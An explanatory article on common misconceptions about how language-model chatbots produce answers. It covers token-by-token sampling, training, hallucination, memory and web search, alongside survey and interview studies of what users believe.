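# Lay misconceptions about how language models generate text

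## How does a chatbot produce an answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and hundreds of millions of people use them. Each is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Few users have been taught how this works, so they have formed their own ideas. Some believe the program looks answers up, or searches the web for every reply. Some believe it works internally in English and then translates. Others believe it thinks much as a person does.

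These ideas affect how people use chatbots. Someone who believes that every reply comes from a web search has less reason to check a date, and someone who believes that the program forgets each conversation may type in things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Several of the ideas are also partly true of current products, so explaining where each one goes wrong requires a fairly exact account of how chatbots work. Engineers agree on that account in outline. People disagree about whether words like "understand" apply to chatbots, but one can follow how an answer is produced without settling that.

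### One question, one token at a time

When someone asks a chatbot "Who wrote Frankenstein, and when did it come out?", the software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is usually several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Other models split it differently.

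The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions, but not later ones. By the last layer, the numbers at the final position can reflect the whole question. The network then converts those numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

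Here are four rounds of this with invented probabilities. To keep the table short, each year counts as a single token.

| Round | Reply so far | Probabilities for the next token | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "Mary" 0.90, "Frankenstein" 0.06, "The" 0.03, all others 0.01 | "Mary" |
| 2 | Mary | "Shelley" 0.97, "Wollstonecraft" 0.02, all others 0.01 | "Shelley" |
| 3 | Mary Shelley | "in" 0.60, "wrote" 0.35, "published" 0.04, all others 0.01 | "in" |
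| 4 | Mary Shelley in | "1818" 0.78, "1816" 0.12, "1831" 0.06, all others 0.04 | "1818" |

The vocabulary also contains a token that marks the end of a reply. If it comes up in the fifth round, the loop stops and the user reads "Mary Shelley in 1818". The chance of getting exactly those words is the product of the four probabilities, 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.60 × 0.78, or about 41 percent. Most of the remaining 59 percent belongs to replies that give the same facts in other words.

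Some of it does not. The software usually picks by a weighted random draw, and in round 4 the draw could fall on "1816". The user then reads "Mary Shelley in 1816", which is wrong, in the same even tone. (Shelley began the book in 1816 and brought out a revised edition in 1831. Both years turn up near the title in a great deal of writing, which is the kind of reason a wrong token gets a real share of the probability.)

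A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw a less probable token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At 0.5 that means squaring, so "1818" goes from 78 percent to about 97, while "1816" drops to about 2. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample a user sees. Someone who asks once and gets 1816 can't conclude that the model hasn't learned the right year.

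Replies can vary even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the variation to the servers, which process many people's requests together in batches. The size of a batch changes with the load, and this changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of the result, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen. After He rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

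Users can't see any of this in a chat window. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the reply appears there as one block of finished text. Many current chatbots also generate a long stretch of intermediate text before the reply and show the user only part of it or none. The same loop generates this text, and the reply depends on it.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the text and on the weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Training sets the weights, in two stages.

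In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each token from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "1818", the penalty is about 0.25 if the network gave it a probability of 0.78, and about 2.1 if it gave it 0.12. After each batch of text, the training software shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network's probabilities follow the patterns of the text, including grammar, style and a very large number of facts.

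The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text, and the network computes an answer as it runs. Lin stresses that training does not produce a table of ready-made completions. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with a model that continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they replace one intermediate list of numbers in that run with the corresponding list from a run about the Eiffel Tower, the model continues with "Paris" instead. Models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, especially famous ones, but most output recombines patterns from many sources.

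A network that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Given the Frankenstein question, it might continue with a second quiz question, since questions often come in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on example instructions with good responses and then, commonly, on human preferences. In this second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training raises the probability of the kind they favoured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes pretraining on public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by the training that made the network an assistant. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it does not put a polite filter on top of a neutral model, as people sometimes imagine.

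After training, a chatbot's weights stay fixed. Answering a question uses them without changing them, so when a user corrects the date of *Frankenstein*, the correction affects the rest of that conversation but not the network. This is also why models have a knowledge cutoff, which was June 2026 for the two Claude models that Anthropic described that September. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This practice may change. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" and describes a new company that aims to build systems that keep learning.

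Conversations can affect a model's weights, but only through a later round of training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if a particular setting is on. Any effect would reach everyone who used the resulting model.

### Why the same process gives true and false statements

The same procedure produced both 1818 and 1816. Researchers call fluent output that is false or invented a "hallucination", which misleadingly suggests that the network has malfunctioned.

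Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Their explanation starts with pretraining, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Mix true statements from that text with an equal number of random false ones, and set the model to sort them, counting as true whatever it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of error when it generates statements is at least about twice its rate of error when it sorts them. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small for facts like birthdays.)

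A model will produce errors wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart. Models seldom misspell, because spelling has patterns that a network can learn. Birthdays are harder because nothing in a person's name indicates the date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

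That figure goes back to an earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The title overstates the result, which concerns arbitrary facts that the training text mentions once. The proof gives no statistical reason why pretraining should make a model invent facts that recur, or answers to systematic problems such as arithmetic. The date of *Frankenstein* recurs constantly, and a good current model would give "1818" a probability far above the 0.78 in the table.

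A model could also avoid ever saying anything false by answering "I don't know" to everything. Fine-tuning doesn't teach models to say this when they should, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to do well on such tests will guess.

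Other tests subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Anthropic reports results from one such test, which has questions from 41 subjects and doesn't allow web search. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was too small to mean much.

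It is not entirely clear how much fine-tuning helps overall. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect as still under debate. The paper traces errors to pretraining, fine-tuning and the moment of use.

### The chatbot around the model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a language model. It puts the company's standing instructions before whatever the user types, keeps the conversation, filters some of what goes in and out, and connects the model to tools such as web search. This layer can matter a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, the version for the general public, has classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the conversation and block certain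 requests in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, a classifier sometimes passes the conversation to a less capable model, so two different models may have written the replies in a single chat.

The distinction also clears up most of the confusion about what a chatbot "knows" or "remembers". Lin separates three places where information can be stored. The first is the weights, which contain the association between *Frankenstein* and 1818. The second is the context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply, including the user's question, the company's instructions and the conversation so far. The context has a maximum length, and material that no longer fits has no further influence. The third is any store outside both, such as a database of notes about the user, a folder of files or the web. Each run of the network uses only the weights and the context, so a note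 in a database has no effect until the product copies it into the context.

ChatGPT's memory works by this kind of copying. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, from April 2024 ChatGPT could save short notes during a conversation, typically when the user asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful. *Dreaming* compares replies to the same questions with and without memory. In one example, the user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, and recommends a particular trigger. The difference comes from the extra text about the user and requires no change to the network. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.

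Web search follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes the steps. The developer must first make the tool available. The model may then generate a request to search, which is itself a string of tokens. Anthropic's software recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues generating. In the page's example, the question is when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model generates the query "claude shannon birth date", the software returns a Wikipedia page, and the reply gives 30 April 1916 with a citation. The model can request several searches before it completes a reply.

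A chatbot may also answer without searching. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when asked about recent events or current prices, or when explicitly asked to look something up. It answers directly when asked for established facts or creative writing, or when greeted. Developers can instruct it to search more or less often, and can cap the number of searches.

Fetching documents and putting them in the context is called retrieval, and it can improve answers a great deal. Lin cites a test in which retrieval made GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 33 to 49 percent more factually accurate than the same model without it. If a page with the publication date of *Frankenstein* enters the context, the probability of "1818" in round 4 might go from 0.78 to 0.99. But the model still generates the sentence token by token from probabilities instead of copying it from the page, and the page may be wrong.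 *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes a 2023 finding that models asked whether a statement followed from a given text could answer based on whether the statement had appeared in their training data, and neglect the text.

### When a wrong idea is a misconception

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works that people use to predict what it will do and decide how to deal with it. Lin notes that engineers also have folk theories, alongside their technical knowledge.

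A folk theory can be inaccurate and still be useful. The classic statement of this is *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), in which the cognitive scientist Donald Norman held that the models people form of devices "need not be technically accurate" but "must be functional". Norman watched experienced users work through arithmetic problems on three types of pocket calculator. They pressed CLEAR before every problem, often several times, although two of the three types did not need clearing at all. One explanation they gave was that the calculator had several registers and the later presses cleared the others. This was true of the third type, which took two presses to clear everything, but not of calculators in general. Still, the extra presses took only a fraction of a second and spared users from having to remember which calculators needed clearing.

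The same uncertainty caused other problems. One person needed to clear the display halfway through a problem but hesitated, unsure whether the button would also erase the stored numbers. Another wrote intermediate results on paper instead of using the calculator's memory.

This is why inaccuracy alone does not make a belief a misconception. Here, a misconception is a folk theory, or part of one, that leads to wrong expectations about what the system does. Lin similarly calls a claim a misconception when it confuses things that need to be distinguished, such as the model's weights and an external store, and so invites a mistaken inference. For example, the belief that ChatGPT remembers its users is adequate when the memory feature is on and a user mostly wants to avoid repeating a dietary restriction. But a user who deletes a conversation and expects ChatGPT to have forgotten its contents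 may be mistaken, because saved memories are stored separately and OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not necessarily delete them.

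## What do people believe happens when a chatbot answers?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it replies to them, and gave them four answers to choose from. Forty-five percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28 percent said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, the answer that matches the token-by-token loop. Another 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a human in the background writes each reply.

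The figures on understanding come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalysed the full data Searchlight and Tavern released from their poll. Searchlight's own report was mostly about attitudes to AI. The pollsters weighted the sample to match the US adult population, and the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points.

| Question | Accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
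| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is it doing when it replies? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a script: 21%; a human writes the reply: 6% |
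| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Most people know that chatbots produce text, but far fewer know how they gained that ability. A third think that programmers wrote rules for how to write. This was true of many chatbots before language models, but it is not true of ChatGPT or Claude. The belief that people typed in the answers is partly right about fine-tuning but wrong about pretraining. College graduates and frequent AI users were more likely to answer this question correctly, and older people were more likely to think that programmers wrote the rules.

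Regular chatbot users answered the question about replies almost the same way as everyone else, with 27 percent choosing next-word guessing and 44 percent choosing the database. About 30 percent of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes. If these are the regular users, there were roughly 700 of them, and the margin of error for a group that size is nearly 6 points. A small advantage for regular users could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one. The blog post also describes it as surprising that non-users did slightly better than users on hallucination, 52 percent to 49, but a three-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance.

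### What a multiple-choice answer can show

Some of these people were probably guessing. The published shares for the four answers to the question about replies add up to 100 percent, so they include no "don't know" responses.

It is possible to put rough limits on the guessing. If everyone had picked at random, each option would have got 25 percent, and the accurate one got only 28. But the human writer got 6 percent. People who pick at random among all four options choose the human writer as often as any other, so they can have added at most 6 points to each option, and they make up at most 24 percent of the sample. A more plausible guesser rules out the human writer as absurd and picks among the other three. The script got 21 percent, so guessers of this kind could have added as many as 21 points to each of the three. In that extreme case only 24 percent of people would really believe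 in the database, and 7 percent in next-word prediction. The database comes out ahead in both calculations. (Guessers may also favour whatever sounds most familiar, which would narrow its lead.)

A bigger problem is that the question didn't offer live web search as an option. For someone who thinks ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds, the closest choice was the database. The 45 percent therefore includes both people who imagine a store of finished answers and people who imagine something like Google. The blog post takes the figure as a sign that people think of chatbots as search engines, but the question can't separate the two groups. The difference matters because only the search-engine picture is ever close to right.

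*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a question that could distinguish between people's beliefs about how chatbots answer: "How do LLMs generate text?" The possible answers are predicting the next most likely word, copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. But only participants who had just been given an explanation of the mechanism answered the question, as a comprehension check, so the results don't measure what the public believes.

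Self-ratings indicate how much people think they know, but not how they think a chatbot works. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that 330 people rated their own technical understanding at an average of 2.82 on a five-point scale, with 39 percent rating it low or very low. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT consults a database could give themselves a five. The Searchlight survey appears to be the only one so far that estimates which mechanism people across a whole population have in mind, and it covers one country in one month.

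### Expecting mistakes

The hallucination question has a different weakness. It tests vocabulary, and a person can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the technical word. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 American adults in May 2025 about the same problem in ordinary language. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18 percent said rarely and 2 percent said never. A majority said it at least sometimes "makes up things that don't exist". So more people probably know about hallucinations than the 51 percent who recognised the term.

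This survey can't show how people think chatbots generate text, though, because it began by defining generative AI as something that creates new content from patterns in existing data. That definition gave respondents much of the answer.

Together, the two surveys suggest that some people believe chatbots look up answers and still expect mistakes. If 45 percent of Americans believe in the database and 70 percent expect mistakes, at least 15 percent must do both. One of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed called AI notoriously inaccurate and blamed it for "getting information from Reddit", where anyone can post anything. That explanation is reasonable if chatbots look things up. Someone who accepts it would worry about bad sources, but would have no reason to expect a reference to a book that has never existed.

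Other respondents held much the same belief but drew the opposite conclusion. When asked about checking results, one wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Another said they never checked because AI tools use existing data from the web. These two comments show how a belief about how AI tools work can become a reason not to check, but most people reported more caution. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes.

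### What AI brings to mind

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults to describe, "in just a few words", the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, came next at 8 percent. Seven percent named images and videos, and 6 percent named generative AI and language models.

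Only 3 percent mentioned search engines. This doesn't conflict with the Searchlight result, because Pew measured what people associate with AI, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" has not said how ChatGPT works. Neither has someone who rates how conscious or humanlike a chatbot seems. Pew's other questions are more relevant. About half of adults use chatbots, and 86 percent of those users search for information with them, according to the full results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). People may not think of a search engine when they hear "AI", but they use chatbots for the same job. Users are also fairly comfortable with chatbots, with 37 percent extremely or very confident in their ability to use one and only 16 percent not confident.

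### In people's own words

Interviews can't show how common a belief is, but they let people describe beliefs that no questionnaire writer has thought of. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 ChatGPT users to explain, partly by drawing, what happened to the messages they typed. The researchers sorted 18 of the users into three groups by how each thought ChatGPT produced a response.

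Four people treated the process as magic. They thought their messages went into a model or a database and an answer came out, but they had little idea what happened in between. One said that she just used the chatbot and had never thought about how it worked.

Eight participants described ChatGPT as what the researchers call a "super searcher". They thought it picks out keywords, searches for them on the internet or in a database drawn from it, and combines the results. One participant expected hand-written rules to match keywords to databases, and another thought humans helped to produce the replies. A third thought the data it searched included other users' conversations.

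The remaining six, who all had technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that generates each word from the user's message and the words it has already generated. The researchers call this the "stochastic parrot", after a critical nickname for language models.

Eight out of nineteen is close to Searchlight's 45 percent, but the sample is so small that this may be a coincidence. The details are more useful than the count because some super searchers combined a database with rules or human help, while Searchlight's respondents had to choose between a database, a script and a human writer. Someone with a combined theory could reasonably have ticked any of the three.

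These interviews took place in 2023, when ChatGPT usually answered from its weights and the context alone, so the super searcher idea was mostly wrong. It can be nearly right for a chatbot that does search. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at King's College London use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students most often thought that Copilot ran a web search on their prompt and summarised the results. The researchers call this "surprisingly close" to what happens, since Copilot retrieves information from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Copilot also displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while the students waited.

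Even so, thinking of Copilot as a search engine led the students to some doubtful predictions. Many expected the same question to get the same answer later if the web pages behind it had not changed. That leaves out the random draw that picks each token. The students widely agreed that Copilot chose information by popularity, but they meant different things by this, including the top results in Google, the pages with the most clicks, and the claims that the most sources repeated. Several suspected paid placement, as in search advertising.

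They also trusted citations, usually without opening them. One student, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, approved of a link because it seemed to come from a health service. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, and "Sage and thyme" was a mnemonic. The student still thought the claims about thyme sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were true.

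The belief that chatbots look up their answers also appears outside studies of students. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, participants often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases.

### Where the company fits in

People also have theories about who is involved in a reply. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia, an outside company. The researchers stopped each booking before it went through, showed participants a picture of a successful one, and asked them to draw where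 their information had gone.

For Gemini, the drawings fell into four groups:

- Nine people drew the chatbot as an agent that sent their request straight to the hotel service. Google, as the company behind the chatbot, did not appear.
- Four thought that Gemini did most of the work itself and exchanged information with Google along the way.
- Four saw Gemini as a window through which they dealt with Google, which did the real work.
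- Four drew Gemini and Google as one and the same.

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the agent, but OpenAI, which runs the model and receives every message, was missing from their drawings of the data flow. Participants also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and had fewer concerns about it, although it involved an extra company. Wang and colleagues link this to participants' simpler picture of the arrangement.

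This counts as a misconception because it leads people to overlook a company that holds their data. A folk theory can also depend heavily on the product. Twelve of the 21 interviewees explained Gemini and ChatGPT differently within the same interview of about an hour. The brand probably contributed, since all of them already knew Google and several trusted Gemini for that reason.

### What children say

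The evidence on children is thinner. Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025), in *Ask Me Anything*, built a chatbot on an older OpenAI model and instructed it to discuss only astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes. Sixty-three pupils at a public school in the north-eastern United States, aged either about 7 or between 12 and 14, tried it for three to ten minutes each. Afterwards, 31 children answered a survey with a question about how the chatbot answered them.

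The children most often chose "a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers", which received 24 selections. Five selections went to an option in which smart people program the answers and the chatbot also uses the internet, and three went to searching the internet. Eight children were not sure. The counts are rough, since they add up to 40 although 31 children answered and most reportedly chose one option.

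The children's answers do not show that they understand chatbots better than adults do. Vahedian Movahed and Martin suggest that the popular choice may reflect a basic grasp of machine learning. But a child who mistakenly thought that the chatbot was learning from the conversation would have picked the same option, even though the model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers also considered every option except "not sure" partly correct, so the question could not identify misconceptions. Adults simplified the questions and read them aloud for the youngest children.

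### What people think a chatbot remembers

What people believe about a chatbot's memory affects what they are willing to type. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly in their early twenties, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The users gave four kinds of answer, but the paper doesn't report how many users gave each.

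Some people thought a chatbot's memory lasted for a single conversation, which is correct for a chatbot without a memory feature. People who believed this opened a new chat when the old one kept following a bad instruction. That often works, although saved notes can carry over if the memory feature is on.

Others thought that memory meant training the model on their chats. One participant wondered whether the company relabelled past chats and put them "into its model for training", and worried about where the data would end up. Lin warns about this confusion between the weights and an external store. The worry is reasonable, but ChatGPT has a separate setting for training on chats, so a user who switched off memory would not have prevented it.

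A third answer, more common among people with some technical experience, was that the chatbot selects and summarises information. One of them described it extracting the important points and storing them in a separate "memory", which is close to OpenAI's own account. Many participants said they didn't know. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all, and another, who worked in AI research, had never used the memory feature.

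The 19 users in the earlier ChatGPT interviews also disagreed about what happened to their messages. Ten thought their input became training data, and eight thought the company used it only to judge the quality of responses. Two of the ten believed their input trained a personal model that nobody else used. One of these two had noticed that answers improved a great deal during a conversation. She was right about the improvement, but the longer context explains it without any change to the model's weights. The other was reluctant to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled her model. Before Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the subject, only three of the 19 had mentioned that a model can memorise what users type and reproduce it for other people.

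*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) studies these beliefs through real chat logs. In one, a user asks the chatbot for the system message "that I passed on to you earlier", and it replies that it retains nothing from one interaction to the next. Another user insists, "no, i gave you the script already". The researchers did not count people as mistaken if they mentioned an old conversation but pasted in the relevant parts, since those people seemed to know that the chatbot needed them.

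Researchers who use chat logs avoid suggesting answers to people, but they have to infer what those people believe. Someone who refers to last week's chat may only be checking whether the chatbot remembers it. The same request might also work today in a chatbot with memory, so the logs can show that an expectation was wrong only for the product the person was using.

The opposite mistake, expecting too little memory, leaves no such trace in a chat but may have more serious results. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. One records that the user finds marijuana helpful for slowing down, and another that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation would not expect either note to exist. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research by Malki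 and colleagues in which many participants also had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and about what deleting their data would do.

### More than one theory at a time

Most of these beliefs have no population estimate. Searchlight's figures cover the beliefs that a chatbot looks answers up in a database, follows a script or has a human writing its replies, along with the two wrong accounts of how AI learns. The evidence on live web search, memory, training on users' chats and the company's role comes from chat logs or from interview studies of about 20 people each. None of the surveys asked whether people think a chatbot translates from English. Researchers could add questions about these beliefs to a national survey, but people don't always have one stable theory to report.

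In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. The researchers showed participants mock-ups of a chatbot that labelled its answers to a medical question with a confidence level, such as 85 percent, and asked what the label meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought that 100 percent would mean "100% accurate to what the source said", which assumes that the chatbot copies from a source. Another took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had double-checked its answer, as a careful person would. Several participants moved between conflicting interpretations during their interview.

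People's explanations can also change with the situation. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Users with a computing background or a lot of experience treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. Someone could, without contradicting themselves, tick "database" in a survey and still react like the novices when a conversation goes wrong, because the survey question is about an ordinary reply. In a better survey, people would see a particular reply from a particular product and could choose more than one answer about what produced it.

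## Does a chatbot search the web or look answers up?

A person who thinks that a chatbot looks things up may mean that the model holds a database of finished answers, that the program searches the web before every reply, or that the reply summarises search results. Each can be true or false independently of the others. The Searchlight poll could not distinguish between these beliefs, and the "super searchers" whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed tended to combine them.

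No language model holds a database of answers. ChatGPT mostly lacked web search when OpenAI released it in late 2022, but it now searches the web before some replies. When a chatbot searches, its reply is usually close to a summary of the results, though the model may fill in parts from what it learned in training.

### Memorised text without a database

A database stores records under keys. Given a key, the software returns the matching record unchanged or reports that none exists. A language model has no records or keys. It computes probabilities whether or not its training text contained anything relevant, so it has no step that reports a missing record.

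Even so, training can lead models to reproduce some passages word for word, which looks much like retrieval. The Gettysburg Address, for example, appears on many web pages, nearly always in the same words. Each time the speech appeared in pretraining, adjustments to the weights made "seven" a little more probable after "Four score and", and made each later word more probable after the words before it. After enough repetitions, these probabilities are close to 1.

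Small differences in those probabilities matter a lot over a long passage. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 at each step of a 100-token passage. The chance of drawing the whole passage correctly is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90 percent. At 0.9 per step, the right token is still by far the most probable, but the chance of a perfect copy falls to about 1 in 38,000. The output would start like the original and then drift away from it. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, both passages would come out word for word. The software doesn't fetch a stored copy in either case, and the weights that produce the passage also help produce everything else the model writes.

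Two programming conversations in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* show that a chatbot's accuracy can depend on how often something appears in its training text. In each, a user wanted a program to analyse a dataset that the chatbot could not open. For the Titanic passenger list, a standard exercise for beginners, the chatbot wrote code with the real column names, which the researchers presume are common in the training text. For a little-known weather dataset, it wrote code for columns called Month, Day and Hour, which did not exist, and the program failed. When the user reported the error, the chatbot told them to make sure that the columns were in the dataset. A database would have had no entry for the weather data, but the model produced column names for both datasets in the same style.

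People who picture a lookup table may also assume that everything a chatbot writes is copied. Lin finds traces of this view in academic publishers' rules for authors. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warn that a model may reproduce substantial text from existing sources. Lin accepts that this happens, but argues that the warning draws attention away from more common problems, such as paraphrasing without credit and borrowing the structure of someone's argument. Readers can check whether a passage is copied by comparing it with possible sources.

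### One question with search off and on

In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least once a week. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes one who asked about upcoming football games in the Big Ten, an American college league, a few days after a chatbot had answered the same question with last year's schedule. A chatbot can make that mistake with search off or on, but in different ways.

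Suppose a user names a team and asks when it plays on Saturday. With search off, the model has only its weights and the context. The company's instructions may include today's date, but the weights reflect text from before the knowledge cutoff. By then, people had written about last year's games for a whole season, while this year's schedule may have been new or not yet published. Last year's opponent may therefore get the highest probability. Random sampling could also combine last year's opponent with this year's date, producing a game that is on no schedule. A well-tuned model may reply that it can't see current schedules. If it names a game, the user has no retrieved page to check it against.

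With search on, an error can enter at any of these steps:

1. The model generates a request to search, or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the user gets an answer from the weights and may not notice.
2. The model words the query. If it leaves out the year, old schedules are more likely to come up.
3. The search engine picks and ranks the pages. The top one may be out of date, or simply wrong.
4. The software adds text from the pages to the context. One page may list several seasons, and two pages may give the kick-off in different time zones.
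5. The model writes the reply. The right date is now much more probable, but the model can still take it from the wrong row, or supply a kick-off time that none of the pages gave.
6. The reply includes a link. The linked page may support the date and not the time that stands next to it.

Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed some people who ran into the third problem. One noticed that every article linked in a reply was from early 2024. Another was following a fast-moving story and got month-old links. Both spotted the problem because they already knew the subject well, and they responded with more specific prompts.

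Despite all these steps, retrieval can be very accurate. Lin cites a test of questions about scientific papers in which PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole papers, had a precision of 85 percent. Experts with doctorate-level training, who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions, reached 74 percent. PaperQA2 is a specialised research tool, though, so its result is weak evidence of how accurately a general chatbot reads a football schedule.

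### When a chatbot searches

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity can now search the web. According to King's Digital Lab's *Before AI agents act for us*, search became widely available in ChatGPT in late 2024. Some paying subscribers had a browsing feature earlier.

In many products, including Claude, the model decides whether to search. People often imagine a more rigid process. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman and colleagues had 24 employees of a large international technology company use a workplace chatbot that could search for information. According to a summary in the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 talked about search when they explained the chatbot, and only 9 mentioned ideas such as language models (at least two mentioned both).

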